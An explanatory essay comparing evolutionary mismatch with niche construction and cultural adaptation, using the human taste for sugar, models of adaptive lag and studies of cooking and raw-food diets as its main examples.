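# Niche construction and cultural adaptation as alternatives to evolutionary mismatch

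## What evolutionary mismatch and niche construction mean

Evolutionary mismatch is harm that arises because a trait evolved under conditions different from those an organism now lives in. Niche construction occurs when organisms change their surroundings, or move to new ones, and so change the natural selection that acts on them. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists use both ideas to explain how people fare in surroundings that no earlier human lived in, and a taste for sugar illustrates both.

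Evolutionary mismatch and niche construction offer different accounts of a city where every corner shop sells cheap sugar. On the mismatch account, people there inherited a liking for sweetness from ancestors who found it mainly in ripe fruit and honey, at times when food was short. The liking has stayed the same while the supply has become almost unlimited, and tooth decay, weight gain and diabetes follow. On the niche construction account, people bred the cane, built the refineries and stocked the shops because they enjoy sweet things, then responded to the harm with dentistry, diet drinks and sugar taxes. The two accounts can both be true of the same city. The dispute is over which explains more about modern life in general, and over how quickly and how well the responses work.

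### The mismatch hypothesis

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) is the classic statement of evolutionary mismatch. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a set of evolved mechanisms. They start from the fact that natural selection has no foresight. An organism receives its genes at conception, and those genes reflect what worked for its ancestors. Selection today will alter later generations, but it cannot explain the design of anyone now alive. So if people behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce, and do so by more than luck, they must have mechanisms that past selection built, and the present must resemble the past in the respects on which those mechanisms depend. Where it does not, the behaviour may no longer help them.

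The "ancestral environment" means the recurring features of past surroundings that bore on a given trait, not a single place such as the African savannah. Tooby and Cosmides argued that people have appetites and emotions that used to maximise their offspring. They disagreed with colleagues who treated people as trying to maximise their offspring in whatever circumstances they met. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the appetite for sugar as a rule: if there is sweet food, eat it at once. The rule helped when sweetness meant scarce calories that would soon be gone. Such rules take thousands of generations to evolve, whereas farming is about 12,000 years old and industry about 250. The result is adaptive lag, a gap between the selection pressures now acting on a population and its current behaviour or traits.

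Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, extend the argument from single appetites to the whole industrial habitat. Only eight or nine generations have lived since the Industrial Revolution began, and about three since industrial growth accelerated in the 1950s. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, one of the most significant human genetic adaptations of the past 30,000 years, took thousands of years to spread, so it is too early to expect clear genetic signs of adaptation to factories and traffic. Longman and Shaw therefore examine reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function, on which survival and reproduction depend, and the chronic stress that impairs all four. They report that sperm concentration fell by 51.6 per cent worldwide between 1973 and 2018. They also cite a study of 345,143 Dutch residents that linked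 living in less green neighbourhoods to more infections, and experiments in which people did worse on tests of attention and memory after walking for 50 to 55 minutes through a city centre than after a similar walk through a forest. They conclude that industrialisation has harmed human fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, and propose mismatch as a hypothesis to explain the harm.

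There is broad but uneven evidence that industrial surroundings impair some bodily functions. The inference that this impairment lowers fitness is much weaker. A lower sperm concentration need not mean fewer children where couples already choose to have fewer than they could. The human population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, largely because far more children survived to adulthood, and any assessment of fitness has to include that survival. Many of the studies also compare one modern setting with another, such as a leafy district with a bare one, and some of the experiments last only minutes. Longman and Shaw ask for trials that last days.

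### What it takes to establish a mismatch

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao, Wilson and Sober, 2024) sets out what a researcher must show to call a modern problem a mismatch. In its notation, T is the trait, E1 is the environment in which the trait evolved, and E2 is the new environment. The core claim is that T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1. In E1, T may have been useful, neutral or harmful in some other way.

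Their clearest case is water insects that lay eggs on solar panels, where the eggs die. The trait is attraction to polarised light, E1 is the surface of ponds and E2 is the panels, which polarise light even more strongly than water does. Horváth and colleagues, who ran the experiments, could find a remedy because they had worked out this mechanism. White borders around the panels made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

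Applied to sugar, the conditions come out like this:

| What a researcher must specify | The taste for sugar |
|---|---|
| The population | Humans in general, though groups may differ in how their bodies handle sugar |
| The trait (T) | The preference for sweet food. Obesity and diabetes are outcomes, not the trait |
| Inheritance | Strong grounds: newborns already prefer sweet liquids |
| Effects in E1, and the mechanism | Sweetness marked ripe, calorie-rich food, and prompt eating secured it before it was gone |
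| Effects in E2, and the mechanism | The same urge now meets cheap refined sugar all year round, and overeating damages the heart and metabolism |

Two rows are less secure than they look, the first being the row on E1. As Lloyd and colleagues point out, nobody can raise a human who dislikes sugar and compare that person with one who likes it, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as studies of living populations with older diets. Those populations also differ from city dwellers in fat, fibre, exercise and much else, so it is hard to attribute the damage to the appetite for sugar alone.

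The other is the row on E2, where the meaning of "harm" is unclear. Lloyd and colleagues count either a loss of fitness or a loss of welfare. In discussing fat and sugar, they refer to a new selection pressure, which is a claim about fitness, but then name damage to health. Much of that damage comes after people have had their children, so sugar is a good case of mismatch if harm means damage to health, but a doubtful one if it means a loss of fitness. Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree, so a partly supported case still has some value.

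Yong and colleagues add that an unpleasant response counts as mismatch only if the conditions that trigger it lie outside those under which it evolved. Grief after a death and fear of a threat, for example, are unpleasant but can be evolved responses working normally.

### Niche construction and its vocabulary

Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, credit the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin with bringing the idea to prominence. Lewontin objected to the picture of organisms adapting passively to conditions that change for reasons of their own. With O for the organism and E for its environment, that picture amounts to

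dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E).

Lewontin put the organism into the second equation as well:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(O, E).

Through niche construction, organisms help create the selection pressures they later face. Laland and colleagues define it by two criteria: an organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must influence selection on that organism or another. Whether a population then evolves in response is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The modification doesn't have to benefit the organism that makes it, so seabirds whose droppings turn island shrub into grassland are also niche constructors.

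*Counteractive* niche construction cancels a change in conditions, as clothing does with cold, and tends to close the gap between E1 and E2. *Inceptive* niche construction starts a new change, as farming did, and tends to open a gap. A single invention can do both. Heating a house counteracts the cold of a northern winter, but it also makes it possible to live mostly indoors. People in countries such as Canada and Britain now spend about 93 per cent of the day there, according to Longman and Shaw. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the spread of eye disorders to eyes developing indoors, focused on near things, and people counteract these disorders with glasses.

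Organisms can leave altered surroundings to later generations, which biologists call *ecological inheritance*. A beaver's dam, for example, may go on changing the lives of other beavers after its builder dies. A child born in the sugar-filled city inherits its shops in the same way. The child also learns from other people what to buy and how to cook it. This learning of knowledge, skills and norms from others is called *cultural transmission*. If each generation improves on what it learned, the result can be *cumulative culture*, which is know-how, such as sugar refining, that no individual could have invented alone. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman argued in *Niche construction, biological evolution, and cultural change* (2000) that culture amplifies the human capacity to modify selection. Most of these cultural practices are not themselves biological adaptations. *Niche construction in the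 human sciences* describes them as products of more general adaptations, such as the ability to learn from others and to teach.

Culture, though learned, can also fall behind changing conditions. When Italy decentralised its government in the 1970s, northern provinces produced more efficient administrations than southern ones. The political scientist Robert Putnam traced the difference to forms of social organisation about a thousand years old, and Lloyd and colleagues read this as a cultural mismatch.

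Culture and genes can also change each other, a process called *gene-culture coevolution*. Dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, so the gene variants for this ability became more common. Dairy farming is in turn more beneficial where many people have those variants.

The last term is *proxy reward*, a signal that people pursue for itself and that once tracked something useful. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, a review for psychologists, describes how such signals go wrong, either by becoming more intense or plentiful than they used to be or by losing their old link with fitness. Sweetness can fail in both ways. In an ordinary soft drink, it still tracks calories, but more calories no longer do the drinker any good. In a diet drink, it does not track calories at all.

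### Three standards of fit

Laland and Brown (2006) argue, in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, that people build their world largely to suit themselves. Whether that is right depends on whether "suit" means raising people's evolutionary fitness, keeping their bodies and minds working well for a long time, or giving them what they enjoy and would choose. Surroundings that do one of these fail to do another more often than one might expect.

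Early farming is the best-known case in which fitness and health diverged. A farming village could have both more surviving children and sicker adults than a foraging band. Longman and Shaw note that agriculture may have spread because it promoted reproduction. They cite a paper by the anthropologist George Armelagos and two colleagues whose title describes the period as one of population growth and declining health.

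Selection acts weakly on what happens late in life, so it can produce bodies that *The Evolutionary Misfit*, a review of chronic disease, calls sufficient for reproduction "yet suboptimal for long-term health". A gene variant can even help early in life and cause harm later, an effect known as antagonistic pleiotropy. Corbett, Courtiol and colleagues (2018), in *The transition to modernity and chronic disease*, apply this idea to industrial societies, where variants once associated with higher fitness may now contribute to chronic disease.

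Satisfaction is distinct from both health and fitness. The city full of sugar gives people what they like and harms their health, with no clear effect on how many children they leave. Even "what they like" is ambiguous, since someone can enjoy cake and still wish the shop sold less of it. A rich city with good hospitals and small families may do well on satisfaction and many aspects of health but poorly on fitness. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Humans Are Evolved for Nature, Not Cities*, Shaw describes part of this as a paradox, in that industrial societies have produced great wealth, comfort and healthcare, but some of the same achievements damage immune and reproductive function.

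Adaptive lag and mismatch can therefore occur separately. A disease that begins at seventy and doesn't affect fitness can be a mismatch with little or no lag. A couple who want one child and are happy with one may show a lag even though it doesn't harm them.

### Rival explanations and additions

A mismatch can occur even when people created the new conditions themselves, as with the sugar-filled city, because the definition does not depend on who changed the conditions. Lloyd and colleagues list niche construction among the ways mismatches end, and Yong and colleagues suspect that humans are more prone to mismatch than other animals because they invent so much. A history of where E2 came from, or of how people later repaired it, adds to the mismatch account without contradicting its core claim.

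Parts of the niche construction case are compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's account. A heated room in Norway lets a body that evolved in the tropics work properly because the room resembles the tropics in the relevant respect, as their second condition requires. Recent genetic change, such as the spread of the ability to digest milk in adulthood, does not refute them either, because in their account the relevant past begins "one generation ago".

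A real alternative has to contradict part of the mismatch account. Critics might show that the supposed harm is absent by the standard in question, or that it has another cause, such as infection or ageing. They might also show people using learned solutions to do well in conditions unlike any in their past. Tooby and Cosmides reply that even planning for new situations relies on categories that evolved in old ones. This is plausible, but it means conceding that an evolved capacity to learn can cope with a good deal of novelty. How much novelty it can cope with then matters more than whether it relies on evolved categories. Critics can also grant that mismatches occur but deny that modern people carry an unusually large load of them, because people usually repair the damage soon after it appears. Evidence on how long such repairs take can settle this claim about rates.

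To replace the mismatch account of sugar, someone would have to show that diabetes in cities comes mainly from something other than an evolved appetite for sugar and a new abundance of it, or that city dwellers learn to eat sensibly while sugar is still cheap and easy to buy. If they do so only after a tax or ban makes sugar harder to get, both accounts are partly right, mismatch about the appetite and niche construction about the cure.

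## The case that people build surroundings that suit them

Laland and Brown argue that people usually repair mismatches soon after causing them. They accept that every species has some adaptive lag, because selection takes time, but they deny that modern humans have an unusually large one. They suspect that humans lag less than other primates.

Laland and Brown's opponents are evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides, who expect human minds to fit the world of ancestral hunter-gatherers better than a modern city. Their natural allies are human behavioural ecologists, who test whether people's choices maximise lifetime reproduction in the conditions they now face. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, for example, used a model of when female animals accept a mate who already has another to predict when Kipsigis women in Kenya would marry a man who already had a wife. Behavioural ecologists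 have mostly worked in small, remote communities, but Laland and Brown argue that their methods should also work in cities such as London or Tokyo, because people build to suit themselves and then repair most of the problems their building causes. Where people fail to do so, they argue, natural selection changes their genes.

### Building to fit the body

Laland and Brown imagine an ancestral population whose climate swings between hot and cold. Without clothes or shelter, selection would favour bodies suited to heat in some generations and to cold in others, and bodies would always lag somewhat behind the climate. People who dress warmly, light fires or move into caves are exposed to much less of the swing, so they need little genetic change to stay adapted. Termites get the same benefit from their thick-walled mounds, where the temperature varies much less than outside.

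Earthworms moved onto land long ago, but their bodies are still suited to water, where their ancestors lived. They survive on land because their tunnelling and casting (leaving digested soil behind) weaken the soil's hold on its water, which lets them draw large amounts of it into their bodies. Selection therefore still favours a water animal's physiology in worms that live on land. Because the worms have rebuilt the part of the old habitat that their bodies need, someone who compared only pond and field would wrongly predict a severe mismatch.

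Laland and Brown think people have built much of the human world to suit themselves, and give the cup as an everyday example. A cup suits an animal with a dexterous hand that easily reaches its mouth, and is of little use to most others. No gene specifies its shape. People made cups that way because other designs proved less useful.

The cup also suggests a limit to the argument. People notice at once when a cup spills or burns their fingers, so makers soon drop bad designs. They notice much later, if at all, what years of sweet drinks have done to their bodies. Trial and error will therefore suit products to people's comfort and taste more reliably than to their long-term health. Laland and Brown claim only that building typically brings *immediate* fitness benefits, both to those who build and to those who buy the result, and they allow that it may do harm later. But builders and buyers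 may not benefit equally. A soft-drink company learns from its sales whether people like the drink, and it can prosper while its customers' health declines.

### Repairing self-made problems

When building does cause harm, people can respond by building again. The first people to gather in large permanent settlements lived among one another's waste and were exposed to diseases that spread easily in crowds, such as measles, smallpox and typhoid. Laland and Brown call this an adaptive lag that people had brought on themselves. They add that many populations eventually eased the problem by building drains, sewage works and water treatment plants.

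People had lived in cities for thousands of years before they built modern sewers, and many generations of city children died of infections in between. Living in cities also created several harms, and each needed its own remedy. Sewers did little about measles and smallpox, which pass mainly from person to person. Vaccines brought those diseases under control, but the smallpox vaccine dates from 1796 and the measles vaccine from 1963.

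Laland and Brown, however, are comparing culture with genes, and culture does look fast by that comparison. Web spiders had to rely on genetic evolution to deal with a problem they had created themselves, since a web catches food but exposes its owner to birds. Some spiders now build dummy spiders out of silk and the remains of prey, and others drag leaves onto the web to hide behind. Those habits evolved over long periods in which a great many spiders died. Mathematical models also suggest that cultural responses usually come sooner than genetic ones and often make them unnecessary. That is a good reason to expect that most repairs will come from culture, but a weaker reason to expect them within the lifetime of the people harmed.

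Glasses, unlike sewers, leave the cause of the problem in place. Some children carry genes that make them short-sighted if they do a lot of reading and other close work. The same genes did no harm to ancestors who did not read. Glasses correct the children's sight and so weaken selection against those genes, which can then become more common. Laland and Brown do not regard such people as badly adapted, because they judge the whole person, glasses included. This is reasonable as long as people have glasses, but the population's fit to its surroundings now depends on a supply of them.

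### How fast genes can follow

Sometimes people cannot fix a problem they have caused because they have no remedy, cannot afford one, or do not know that they are the cause. If the problem affects survival or reproduction for long enough, gene variants that protect against it will spread, as the milk-digestion variants did after dairying began and the sickle-cell variant did where forest clearing brought malaria.

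In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, Laland, Kendal and Brown (2007) recommend that researchers reject the adaptive-lag hypothesis. They list five great challenges of the past 100,000 years: the spread out of East Africa, an ice age, farming, crowding, and closeness to animals that carry disease. People brought about all of these except the ice age. Early scans of the human genome found signs of strong recent selection in nearly two thousand genes, including many that are active in the brain, though Laland and his colleagues call the methods used "far from perfect".

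Each genuine mark of selection in these scans is also evidence of a mismatch between people and their surroundings that culture did not correct in time. Selection leaves a mark on the genome only where some people died earlier or had fewer children than others, usually for many generations.

*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 63 field studies of 62 species and found a median strength of selection of 0.16. Laland and Brown say selection of that strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around the average, and for men's height it is roughly 7 centimetres.

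The breeder's equation, a basic tool of evolutionary genetics, allows a check. For a single trait measured in standard deviations it reads

R = h² × β.

R is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection gradient, β, measures how steeply reproductive success rises with the trait. A gradient of 0.16 means that an individual one standard deviation above the average leaves about 16 per cent more offspring than the average individual. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the genetic differences that make offspring resemble their parents. Laland and Brown do not state a heritability, but a value of 0.25 reproduces their result: 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 standard deviations a generation, so a change of one standard deviation takes 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 generations.

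The arithmetic is sound, but the pace lasts only under certain conditions:

- Selection has to keep pushing the same way. Kingsolver and colleagues' median ignores the sign of each estimate, so pushes up and pushes down count alike. *What Limits Directional Selection?*, a later review, lists reversals over time or from place to place among the possible reasons why selection does not add up, along with opposing selection on a linked trait.
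- The trait itself has to cause the difference in success. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* concerns a trait that did not evolve despite apparent selection on it. Good feeding, for instance, can alter a trait and also raise an animal's fitness. The two then go together, but selection is not acting on the genes behind the trait.
- Genetic variation has to last. Selection uses it up, while mutation and the reshuffling of genes replace it. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* notes that a steadily changing environment can itself keep variation high, which helps Laland and Brown's case.

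The figure is also hard to apply to appetites, because more than 80 per cent of the estimates that Kingsolver and colleagues collected concern the form of the body and very few concern behaviour. Most of the estimates came from unreplicated studies with fewer than 135 individuals.

Evolutionary psychologists object that mental mechanisms depend on many genes working together and so change slowly. Laland and Brown reply that some traits known to have changed quickly are also complex and depend on many genes, and that nobody knows the genetic basis of most proposed mental mechanisms. The second point is fair, but it also means nobody can calculate how fast a craving could evolve.

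More recent work suggests a slower pace. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species under steady environmental change. Only about 5 per cent lasted the full 240,000 generations. From these survivors, theory and field data, they conclude that most species can sustain genetic change of no more than about 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations a generation. Laland and Brown's rate is at the top of that range. A population could change faster over 25 generations than it could indefinitely, so the field records that Pagel and colleagues reanalysed are a closer comparison. Among 12 populations that biologists had followed for more than twenty generations, the median change was 0.0185 standard deviations a generation. At that rate,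 a change of one standard deviation takes 54 generations, or more than a thousand years for humans.

Either rate allows for a good deal of genetic change since farming began, but not much since the Industrial Revolution. Over the nine generations since then, a rate of 0.04 standard deviations per generation adds up to about a third of a standard deviation, and a rate of 0.0185 to about a sixth. Nearly all the adaptation to problems that began with factories therefore has to be cultural.

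### Lag behind a moving target

The breeder's equation gives the change in one generation. To find how far a population falls behind when conditions keep changing, biologists use a moving-optimum model, which Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) describe in detail in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. In this model, the best value of a trait moves by k standard deviations each generation. The population evolves slowly at first and falls behind. As the gap grows, selection gets stronger and the population evolves faster, until it moves as fast as the optimum. It then follows at a constant distance, unless the gap is so large that the population dies out.

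*Global change, life-history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* gives a formula for this distance. For a single trait, and with no response except genetic change, it reduces to

lag = k ÷ (γ × G),

where G is the genetic variance, equal to the heritability when the trait is in standard deviations, and γ measures how quickly selection strengthens as the population falls behind. The lag is proportional to k, so if the environment changes twice as fast, the lag is twice as large.

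Individuals can also adjust without any genetic change, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added it to the model. If plasticity takes care of a share b of each change, genes have to follow only the rest:

lag = k × (1 − b) ÷ (γ × G).

The formula can include culture in the same way, whether people change their behaviour to suit new conditions or shield their bodies from them, as with clothing.

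The table compares a population that has no culture with one whose culture cancels 80 per cent of the change in the optimum. In both, G is 0.25 and γ is 0.16, so a population one standard deviation behind the optimum faces a selection gradient of 0.16 and evolves by 0.04 a generation, as in Laland and Brown's calculation. The optimum moves by 0.1 a generation, which Kopp and Matuszewski put near the upper limit of what populations can usually sustain. Lags are in standard deviations.

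| | No cultural response (b = 0) | Culture cancels 80% (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Change left for genes, per generation | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Lag after 9 generations | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Lag after 25 generations | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Final, constant lag | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average fitness lost at the final lag | 39% | 2% |

Culture shrinks the lag to a fifth of what it would otherwise be in every row, since 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The loss of fitness shrinks much more, because it depends roughly on the square of the lag. This is the best quantitative argument for Laland and Brown's position, because it shows that culture can remove most of the harm without cancelling every change. The nine-generation row covers a period about as long as the industrial era. Without culture, the optimum has moved by 0.9 by then and genes have made up only 0.13 of it.

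The model also implies that losing a culture can leave a population worse adapted than if it had never had it. Suppose the culture in the right-hand column collapses after 25 generations. The 2 standard deviations of change it had been absorbing reach the population at once, and the lag jumps from 0.32 to 2.3. The population that never had the culture has a lag of only 1.6, because its genes had been evolving all along. Relying on spectacles carries a mild version of this risk.

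People also influence k, the rate at which conditions change. A society that cancels 80 per cent of each change but makes conditions change five times as fast ends up with the same lag as a society that cancels nothing. The share cancelled, b, can be negative where a practice makes matters worse, as when shops put more sugar within reach of people who already eat too much of it.

Chevin and colleagues assume that genetic variation stays constant, and point out that plasticity may reduce fitness. In the simulations of *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, populations kept up with almost any rate of change when plasticity didn't reduce fitness. When it did, they evolved less of it and relied partly on genes. Similarly, cultural responses such as sewers and vaccines cost money, so poorer populations may have a lower b for the same problem. The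 estimates are also very sensitive to b. Pagel and colleagues cite a model in which great tits could adjust their laying dates to warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with their present plasticity, but to only 0.028°C a year with none.

In these terms, Laland and Brown claim that b is high for most of the changes people make. They give many examples of high values but don't estimate the average or measure lag in humans and other primates. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* estimates animals' lag from the strength of the selection acting on them, and the same method could in principle compare people with chimpanzees, trait by trait. If humans turned out to have the smaller lag, part of the reason could be that they have increased the lag of other primates, many of which now live in forests that people are cutting down.

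### Is niche construction an evolutionary process?

Laland and Brown complain that researchers accept the adaptive-lag hypothesis largely because they think evolutionary theory supports it. They offer niche construction as a rival theory, which holds that organisms' own activities are a cause of evolution alongside natural selection. Many biologists reject that claim. In *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) reviewed a 2003 book in which Laland and two colleagues set out the theory at length. They found niche construction common and the book stimulating, but judged that it did not deliver on its grand claims. They warned that the idea might reveal nothing new even if all organisms alter their surroundings.

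Ten years later, Laland and four sceptics took up the dispute in a joint paper, *The Niche Construction Perspective: A Critical Appraisal* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014). They agree that organisms change the selection that acts on them, that biologists studied many cases of this long before niche construction theory existed, and that standard theory could in principle make any prediction that niche construction theory makes.

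Laland and the sceptics disagree about what counts as an evolutionary process. The sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of genes, and they hold that only four processes cause it: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is change by chance. In their view, dairying changed which genes were useful, much as a change in climate might have, and natural selection then made those genes more common. They think that calling dairying itself an evolutionary process confuses a process with one of its causes. Laland replies that dairying differs from a change in climate because people guide it by what they know and keep it up for generations, and because it develops together with the genes it favours. He argues that it therefore steers selection in a consistent direction, and he would count anything that does so as an evolutionary process. This part of the disagreement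 is largely about how to use a term, as the five acknowledge.

They also disagree about whether niche construction *systematically* suits the organism that does it, which matters more for mismatch. The sceptics say it does not, because natural selection keeps traits that raise fitness and discards those that lower it, and they see no such filter on organisms' effects on the world. Their definition of niche construction, which they take from its advocates, covers every such effect, even a corpse changing the soil beneath it. Laland answers that organisms could not stay alive if they altered their surroundings at random. Selection or learning would remove any building habit that harmed the builder on average, at least in the short term. All five think evidence could settle this, though they differ on how easily.

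Most of the argument against a large human lag still holds if the sceptics are right on both counts. Clothes keep people warm and sewers prevent typhoid whatever biologists call them, and the sceptics can describe both as products of an evolved ability to adjust. The genetic response is natural selection, which neither side disputes. The moving-optimum model comes from standard theory and does not include niche construction.

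Researchers would lose the presumption that surroundings built by an organism probably suit it, and would have to show that building helps in each case, for food as well as for heating. For humans, part of the presumption can be justified on other grounds, since people plan what they make and abandon what disappoints them. But they judge the results mainly by whether they like them, which gives more reason to expect that people's surroundings will satisfy them than that those surroundings will keep them healthy or help them raise more children.

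### Salt, fat and sugar

Laland and Brown expect some failures, such as drug abuse. They accept an argument by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, that harmful practices can spread because finding out which practices are good takes time and effort. They also accept that people have ancient psychological adaptations, such as a fear of strangers, but think these have lasted because the pressures that favored them have lasted, not because genes are slow to change.

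Laland and Brown call cases of adaptive lag "notable as exceptions". Their most familiar example is the craving for salt, fat and sugar. Past scarcity probably explains this craving, which has persisted since the scarcity ended and now makes some people ill. New technology or genetic change may one day solve the problem, they write, but until then "an adaptive lag remains".

It is not clear that sugar is a case of lag by their own definition. They define lag by current selection pressures and cite population growth as their main evidence that people are well adapted, but much of the disease linked to sugar comes too late in life to reduce fertility. If disease is enough to make sugar an exception, other modern diseases that don't reduce fertility should count too, and there could be many exceptions.

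The exception is also a case of people building what suits them. Farmers, food companies and shoppers have together produced a food supply that matches human tastes very closely, and the illness results from that close match.

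## Cooking and the body's dependence on prepared food

People were changing food to suit themselves long before they refined sugar, and cooking is the oldest well-studied example. Cooking has probably also changed the human body. Humans have small teeth and short guts for primates of their size, and people who eat only raw food tend to lose weight even when they can buy whatever they like. If the body now needs prepared food, then people made part of the environment it is adapted to.

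### What heat and pounding do to food

Potatoes, wheat and green bananas store most of their energy as starch, in partly crystalline granules that digestive enzymes break down poorly. When people heat starch with water, the granules lose their ordered structure, a change called gelatinisation, and enzymes can then easily turn the starch into sugar. Pounding breaks food into smaller pieces, which helps enzymes a little, but it cannot gelatinise the starch. The granules are at most a tenth of a millimetre across, and even modern flour mills barely damage them.

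Raw starch is not a complete loss. Bacteria in the large intestine ferment whatever the small intestine leaves, and the body recovers about half the energy in it. Carmody and Wrangham (2009), in *The energetic significance of cooking*, used this to estimate what cooking adds. If D is the share of starch that the small intestine digests, the share of its energy that the body gets is

D + 0.5 × (1 − D).

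For green bananas, the results imply that D is about 0.47 raw and 0.99 cooked. The body therefore gets about 74 per cent of the energy in raw banana starch and nearly all of the energy in cooked starch, so cooking raises the energy obtained by 35 per cent. The increase is about 30 per cent for potatoes and plantains, 14.5 per cent for wheat and 12 per cent for oats. The measurements come from patients whose small intestine empties into a pouch outside the body, so researchers can see what it failed to digest.

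Heat also unfolds proteins, which gives enzymes more places to cut them. *Cooking and the Human Commitment to a High-quality Diet* (2009), by the same two anthropologists, describes a study in which patients with such pouches digested 51 per cent of the protein in raw eggs and 91 per cent in cooked ones. Such a difference matters more for protein than for starch, because the body seems to get no energy from protein that bacteria ferment.

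Cooking has more mixed effects on meat. It toughens the muscle fibres, but the collagen that binds them turns into gelatin at 60 to 70°C, which lets them separate. Browning makes some of the surface protein harder to digest, and meat cooked over an open fire loses fat. When Boback and colleagues fed beef to Burmese pythons, cooking the meat cut the energy the snakes spent on digestion by 13 per cent, grinding it by 12 per cent, and doing both by 23 per cent. Nobody knows how closely human digestion resembles that of a python, which rebuilds much of its gut between meals.

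Most plant fibre remains indigestible after cooking, but heat softens the food by breaking down the pectin that holds plant cells together. Light roasting reduced the work needed to break the wild tubers eaten by the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, by 40 to 59 per cent. In nuts, heat damages the cell walls and the protein layer around droplets of fat. *Cooking increases net energy gain from a lipid-rich food* found that mice got more energy per calorie from cooked peanuts than from raw ones, whereas blending made no detectable difference.

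Heat destroys some plant toxins, though certain crops need much longer treatment. It also kills bacteria such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*. Carmody and Wrangham estimated that if people ate their current amount of farmed meat raw, the resulting fevers would increase the energy their bodies use at rest by 8.4 per cent over a year. With cooked meat, the increase is below 0.01 per cent. Cooking probably saved early hunters less energy, since wild meat tends to carry fewer pathogens.

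### Feeding experiments

These mechanisms could partly cancel one another, so Carmody, Weintraub and colleagues measured their combined effect on mice in *Energetic significance of food processing*. They fed yams in four forms to 17 adult males. Each mouse ate as much as it wanted of each form for four days, with six days of ordinary chow in between.

| Form of yam | Average change in body mass over four days |
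|---|---|
| Raw, whole | −4.3 g |
| Raw, pounded | −3.8 g |
| Cooked, whole | +0.1 g |
| Cooked, pounded | +0.2 g |

Mice weighed about four grams more on cooked food than on raw food, while pounding the food made almost no difference. Because every mouse ate all four diets, differences between individual mice cannot explain the result. When the researchers offered hungry mice all four forms together, all 17 took their first bite from a cooked yam.

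Their later paper, *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* (2011), extended the comparison to meat. Mice weighed more on cooked meat than on raw, and differences in how much they ate or moved did not explain this. According to the public radio station KNAU (2011), the mice still lost weight on meat alone, because mammals are not very good at living on protein.

Other experiments on meat had different results. In *Cooking and the net energy value of meat*, 24 young mice grew up on raw or microwaved steak with some chow, and after 40 days the results appeared to contradict the hypothesis that cooked meat yields more energy. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* reports similar weights in adult mice after four days on raw or cooked meat. The evidence that cooking increases energy yield is therefore strong for starchy food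 but unsettled for meat. Experiments that prevent fat from dripping away may also overstate the energy gained by roasting meat over an open fire.

### People who eat their food raw

Every known human society cooks. The people who come closest to living without cooked food are volunteers in rich countries, and most of the evidence about them comes from Germany. *Consequences of a long-term raw food diet on body weight and menstruation* (Koebnick, Strassner and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 216 men and 297 women who had eaten at least 70 per cent of their food raw for an average of 3.7 years. Since starting the diet, the men had lost an average of 9.9 kg and the women 12 kg. About 15 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women were underweight, and people on stricter diets tended to weigh less. Around 30 per cent of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating.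 About half of the women who ate nothing cooked had no periods.

Loss of menstruation is better evidence of harm to fitness than most studies of mismatch provide, because it bears directly on whether a woman can conceive. *Raw Food Eaters*, a report on a nationwide German survey, found that most of the raw-food eaters surveyed were highly content with their diet and almost 98 per cent meant to continue it.

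Volunteers are a poor sample, however. About half of those in the nationwide survey had changed their diet because of an illness, which could itself affect weight. Many also eat little. *Food and nutrient intake of Hallelujah vegetarians* analysed the food records of 141 Americans on a mostly raw diet of fruit, salads, carrot juice and grain products, and found that women averaged 1,460 calories a day and men 1,830. People eating that little would lose weight even if they cooked all their food. Some may eat little because raw plants are bulky and slow to chew, and others because they want to be thin, but these reasons are hard to distinguish with a questionnaire.

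Carmody and Wrangham respond to the second possibility by pointing to a study in which doctors moved 32 patients with high blood pressure to a diet with 62 per cent of its calories from raw food. The patients had not chosen the diet themselves, yet they lost an average of 3.8 kg in under seven months. But because 28 of the 32 were overweight at the start, the results show that raw food can help people lose weight, not that it starves them.

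In other respects, a rich country is an easy place to live on raw food. Raw-food eaters there can buy ripe fruit, nuts and oil all year, own blenders, and mostly do less physical work than foragers. If many of them still run short of energy, people gathering tough wild plants would presumably do worse. Eating meat did not seem to help, since meat eaters in the German survey were as likely as vegans to be underweight. But that comparison is weak evidence about foragers, who might eat far more raw meat, marrow and organs than German raw-food eaters do.

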